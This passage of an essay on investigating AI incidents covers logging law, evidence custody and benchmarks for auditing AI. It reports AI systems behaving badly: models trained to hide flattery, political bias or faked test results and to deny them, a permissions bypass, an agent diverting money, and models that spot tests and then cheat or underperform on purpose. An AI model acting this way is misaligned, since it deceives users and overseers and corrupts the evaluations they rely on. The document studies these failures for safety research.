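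The EU AI Act's *Article 12* is much less specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability appropriate to their purpose. It lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), delayed the requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

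From the December date, providers of Annex III systems must also keep their logs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement*. The minimum period is generally six months. The amended EU AI Act allows limits on these duties for some products where other safety law gives equivalent protection. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law and excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Article 12 is most likely to help with incidents involving software agents.

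Since 2021, an order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The reports include the time and place, the vehicle's speed, the software version and a written account, but companies can ask the agency to keep some of this confidential. The order does not specify what a car's software must record about its decisions.

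| Requirement | The scene | The system's estimate | The rule or objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN event data recorders | Vehicle's own motion and controls | No | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | No | Software version only |
| UN automated driving rules | Camera images | Detected objects | Not mentioned in GlobalAutoRegs' summaries |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
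| US crash reports | Company's account | Only if the company describes it | Software version, possibly confidential |

The new UN driving rules come closest to what an investigator needs. If a pedestrian is visible in the images but missing from the detected objects, the car made a perception error. If the car detected her correctly but drove on, the fault could be in the predicted path, the planning or the objective, and an investigator would need further records to tell which.

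Engineers can use a recorded software version to work out the objective indirectly. If the manufacturer has kept that version and has to hand it over, engineers can read its rules and rerun it. For a trained network, the manufacturer must also have kept the exact learned values, because the program code alone does not include what the network learned.

Public rules for autonomous weapons are even less detailed. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires realistic testing and calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but it does not list what a weapon must record during an engagement. Classified specifications may require much more. The USS Vincennes already recorded radar tracks, IFF replies and many console actions in 1988, so technical obstacles are unlikely to explain why the public rules lack such a list.

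### Who holds the evidence

The organisation that holds the records often has the most to lose from them. TRL gives the example of a crash in Great Britain in which the recorder confirms that the automation was in control. The company legally responsible for the self-driving system would then be liable, rather than the person in the vehicle. That company would control the main evidence against it if it held the only copy of the data.

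The Vincennes inquiry shows that an organisation can still produce evidence that embarrasses it. A courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory within days. The laboratory signed for them, copied them and reported data that contradicted the crew's account. But the Navy was investigating its own ship, and Iran held other evidence, including any flight recorder and wreckage it had recovered. The US investigators requested this evidence through diplomatic channels but completed their report without it.

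Companies could reduce the risk of tampering by depositing a sealed copy of the log with an independent body soon after an incident. A cheaper method is to deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the log. If anyone later alters the log, its hash will almost certainly no longer match the deposited one. A hash also protects privacy, because nobody can read the log from it. However, it cannot restore a log that the company has deleted, or show that the original entries were accurate.

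Privacy is a good reason to limit what systems keep, since a car's cameras record passers-by and an agent's messages may contain medical or financial details. But removing information can make a record much less useful. If a vehicle recorder omits the date, time and place, an investigator cannot use its data alone to check the weather, the traffic signals or whether a school bus was stopped nearby.

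*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes that companies file incident reports containing redacted logs, the exact model version and non-sensitive settings. They would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. For serious incidents, investigators could examine the model on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. This keeps users' information and trade secrets from being made public, but it depends on someone having the authority to make the company cooperate.

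Telling the two kinds of failure apart also depends on the logs still existing. According to the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store no data by default. If a customer discovered an agent's changes to its accounts six weeks later, the ordinary log would already be gone. The paper recommends longer retention where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases.

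Military secrecy is harder to reconcile with public accountability, because an enemy who knew a battery's exact threshold could exploit it. Investigators with security clearance could replay the incident with the deployed rule and with the intended one, then publish both harm rates while keeping the rules secret. The public would have to trust that the investigators had tested the right rules, but would learn more than it could from the censored Vincennes report.

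## Testing systems and investigators before an incident

An air defense battery might fire on a friendly aircraft after estimating a 0.8 probability that the aircraft is a missile. Its log can show that estimate, but not how often the battery makes this mistake or how low the estimate would have had to be for it to hold fire. Engineers can measure both before an incident, when nobody is yet defending a particular explanation. Researchers have also begun to measure how often investigators make errors, by giving them cases with a known cause.

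### What to measure in advance

Engineers need the detector's error rate in each condition it will meet, because an overall rate can mislead. In an invented example, 950 of every 1,000 friendly aircraft approach an air-defence battery in level flight and 50 approach in a dive. The battery misclassifies 0.5 per cent of those in level flight and 20 per cent of those diving, so its overall error rate is about 1.5 per cent. To an investigator who had only the overall rate, a perception error would look like an unlikely explanation for the loss of a diving aircraft, even though the rate for dives makes it look quite likely.

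Engineers should also feed a series of probabilities to the firing rule of the unit in service to measure the threshold it applies. A trained controller has no separate firing rule to test, so engineers have to estimate its sensitivity and criterion from many encounters.

Engineers also need to know how the system behaves when likely proxies conflict with the intended goal. They can list the features that correlated with reward in training, such as speed, descent or a missing IFF reply, and build scenes in which each one is misleading. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind.

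The replay equipment needs testing as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a simulated environment for software agents and restored each five times. The five copies matched one another in all 24 states tested. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out how far the program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. Engineers should therefore compare a replay with the original run, not only with other replays.

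### Crossing aircraft type with flight profile

The air-defence controller's training scenes could not show whether it fires at missiles or at anything that dives. To find out, engineers can simulate 100 approaches for each combination of aircraft type and flight profile. The table gives five possible results, with invented firing rates.

| Missile, diving | Missile, level | Friendly, diving | Friendly, level | Likely meaning |
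|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 2% | 2% | Fires according to type, as intended |
| 98% | 3% | 97% | 2% | Fires according to flight profile |
| 100% | 100% | 15% | 15% | Fires too readily |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | Distinguishes the types poorly |
| 98% | 98% | 60% | 2% | Goes wrong only on friendly aircraft that dive |

The second pattern could come from a proxy goal or from a detector that labels every diving object a missile. If the battery has a separate detector, engineers can tell which from its labels. The error is in perception if the detector labels a diving friendly aircraft "missile", and in the choice of action if it labels the plane "aircraft" and the battery launches anyway. If the controller produces no labels, engineers would need to examine and alter its internal activity, as researchers did with the maze agent.

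The third pattern suggests a low threshold or an overestimate of how common missiles are. The fourth points to poor evidence or a poor detector. In the fifth, the estimate for diving aircraft might be wrong, or it might be fair but uncertain and still above the threshold. Running the firing rule on the best estimate the evidence supports would distinguish these.

The simulated radar returns must contain enough information to tell the types apart, or even a perfect detector would fail. Engineers can check this by training a separate classifier on an equal mix of all four combinations. They could also run every combination with the friendly transponders on and off to see whether the controller treats a silent transponder as a sign of an enemy.

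### How often investigators find a planted behaviour

Investigators' findings about real incidents can rarely be checked against a confirmed cause, so researchers plant causes themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds and not to admit to them. Some models flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some fake solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results.

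An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about that model's behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied passages, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Similar tools that made the target write the user's messages or begin its answer with chosen words reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent respectively.

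Without the second model's help, these tools made almost no difference. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. It also misread good evidence. One set of summaries plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the agent took this for excessive eagerness to please.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped somewhat with the first group but slightly reduced success on models with the stronger training.

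Therefore, no single figure from this benchmark can serve as an investigator's error rate. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a company deciding what to repair can't act on ten explanations.

### Predicting what a change would do

To attribute a behaviour, an investigator has to find it and also say what would have prevented it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviours that nobody had planted. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs afterwards. One proposed explanation was that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

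The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript of a behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. None of these versions did better than the one that had only the transcript, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three model families.

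The tools' output usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript. It almost never indicated whether one had caused the other.

This matters for claims such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", an example Karvonen and colleagues take from recent safety reports. The claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped if it had thought the bypass was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone runs the experiment. Most of the behaviours in their study were simple, so the tools might do better on elaborate ones, but the study gives no evidence that they would.

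### Finding the responsible agent and step

When several language-model agents work together and fail, an investigator has to find out which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 such systems. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Each expert was unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels before they discussed them. When language models were given the same task, the best accuracies were 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step.

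*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best later result. Its method maps which steps relied on which earlier ones and traces suspicious steps in both directions. It identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the right step in 52.7 per cent. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports nearly the same figures, 72.3 and 50.0 per cent.

Better models account for only part of this progress. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole record and asked it to identify the step. It was right 28.3 per cent of the time, and their own method raised this to 46.2 per cent. On another benchmark, whose runs average 156 steps, the best accuracy they found was 23.6 per cent.

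The consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked the wrong link and spent many later steps trying to recover. An investigator scanning for obvious trouble would probably blame one of those later steps.

High scores can also come from the way people label failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on three sets of customer-service runs. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and people by convention labelled the step where it did so. Only 11.1 per cent of 596 failures had a step after which replay confirmed that the goal could no longer be reached.

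Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the content of the log. On the part of Who&When that uses a hand-built system, always naming the last step finds the decisive step in 12 per cent of cases, while the best original method found it in 8.77 per cent. A fair test should also include failures with no decisive step, because an investigator who always names one will sometimes invent one.

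### Whether planted causes resemble natural ones

Who&When measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. A successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 labels for errors that its makers planted by replaying the start of a run and then inserting one mistake. Its labels are more certain, but the planted errors are much easier to find.

The gap appears across quite different methods. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's internal activity to pick out the decisive step. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked steps by patterns of words and characters. The table gives the share of decisive steps found. The natural failures come from Who&When, except in the last row, which uses a different benchmark.

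| Method | Natural failures | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| One model reading the whole run (Deng and colleagues) | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Deng and colleagues' own method | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% and 33.3% on the two halves | 91.4% |
| Duan and colleagues | 27.1% | 90.9% |

Part of the gap comes from run length and the number of training examples, not from planting itself. Duan and colleagues used runs with planted errors that had about six records each, compared with 27 for their natural failures, so a random guess was right far more often on the planted errors. Their method also had many more planted examples to learn from. But it still found 86.8 per cent of planted errors after they masked the content words, which is hard to explain unless inserting an error leaves traces in the wording that a natural error would not.

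Planted behaviours in language models may have a similar weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training can leave traces that make their models easier to audit. Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because each had helped investigators with specially trained models, but none helped with natural behaviour. Success rates on planted cases therefore probably overestimate success in real incidents involving learned behaviour.

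Planted faults are more realistic in hand-written parts. If engineers set a battery's threshold to 0.2 instead of 0.7 for a test, they create the same fault that a typo would cause in service.

### Two systems that take the same harmful action

A test of investigators has to measure false accusations, because an investigator who always blames the system will never miss one that knowingly caused harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes building two models that take the same harmful action, one knowingly and the other by mistake. Investigators would report on each model to a separate judge, such as another language model, and good reports would incriminate only the model that acted knowingly.

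The researchers tried a rough version in which an agent had to repay a friend. The guilty model had a second task, to send money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. For the innocent case, they let a model repay the friend normally, then replaced the friend's address with the wrong one throughout the model's record.

An investigator could tell these records apart without learning anything about motive, because the payment matches the user's request only in the innocent case. In a harder pair, both users would give the friend's name, and both agents would pay a mistyped address from the contact list. If the investigator corrected the address and reran both cases, the innocent agent should pay the friend, while the guilty one might still try to divert the money.

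The same approach could test whether investigators can tell a perception error from a misspecified objective. The two batteries that fired on the same aircraft, one with a faulty estimator and one with a low threshold, would be a suitable pair. If the designers had wanted the higher threshold in both, good investigators would attribute the first firing to the estimator and the second to the threshold.

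Suppose that one harmful act in ten is done knowingly, and that investigators accuse 90 per cent of guilty systems. If they also accuse 30 per cent of innocent systems, only 25 per cent of their accusations are right, compared with 83 per cent if they accuse 2 per cent of innocent systems. Measuring a rate that low takes many pairs, because even 30 innocent cases without a false accusation would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10 per cent.

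### When a system recognises a test

All these baselines depend on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, and at the same rate in tests it doesn't recognise as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and never takes a shortcut in those, engineers will measure a rate of 2 per cent. If it instead interprets the tests it recognises as inviting shortcuts, and takes them in 40 per cent of those tests, engineers will measure 34 per cent. After an incident, investigators relying on the low figure would be more inclined to look for an unusual outside cause, while those relying on the high figure would be more inclined to blame the model's goals too quickly.

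Both kinds of distortion are plausible, since some Gemini models have recognised which bad action a test was meant to detect and deliberately taken it. The details of a test can also affect how a model behaves. According to the post, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously in puzzle environments, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. In another test, DeepSeek R1 was given a document about the consequences of scoring too well and often interpreted it as an instruction to do badly.

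Engineers can reduce the problem by measuring behaviour on inputs from ordinary use. For the battery, they could disconnect the launcher and play back radar recordings of real flights. This would help even if the controller has no concept of a test, because simulated radar may differ from real radar in ways that affect its decisions. The recordings would give a realistic false-alarm rate. But they would contain few missiles, so engineers would still need simulations or live trials to estimate the hit rate.
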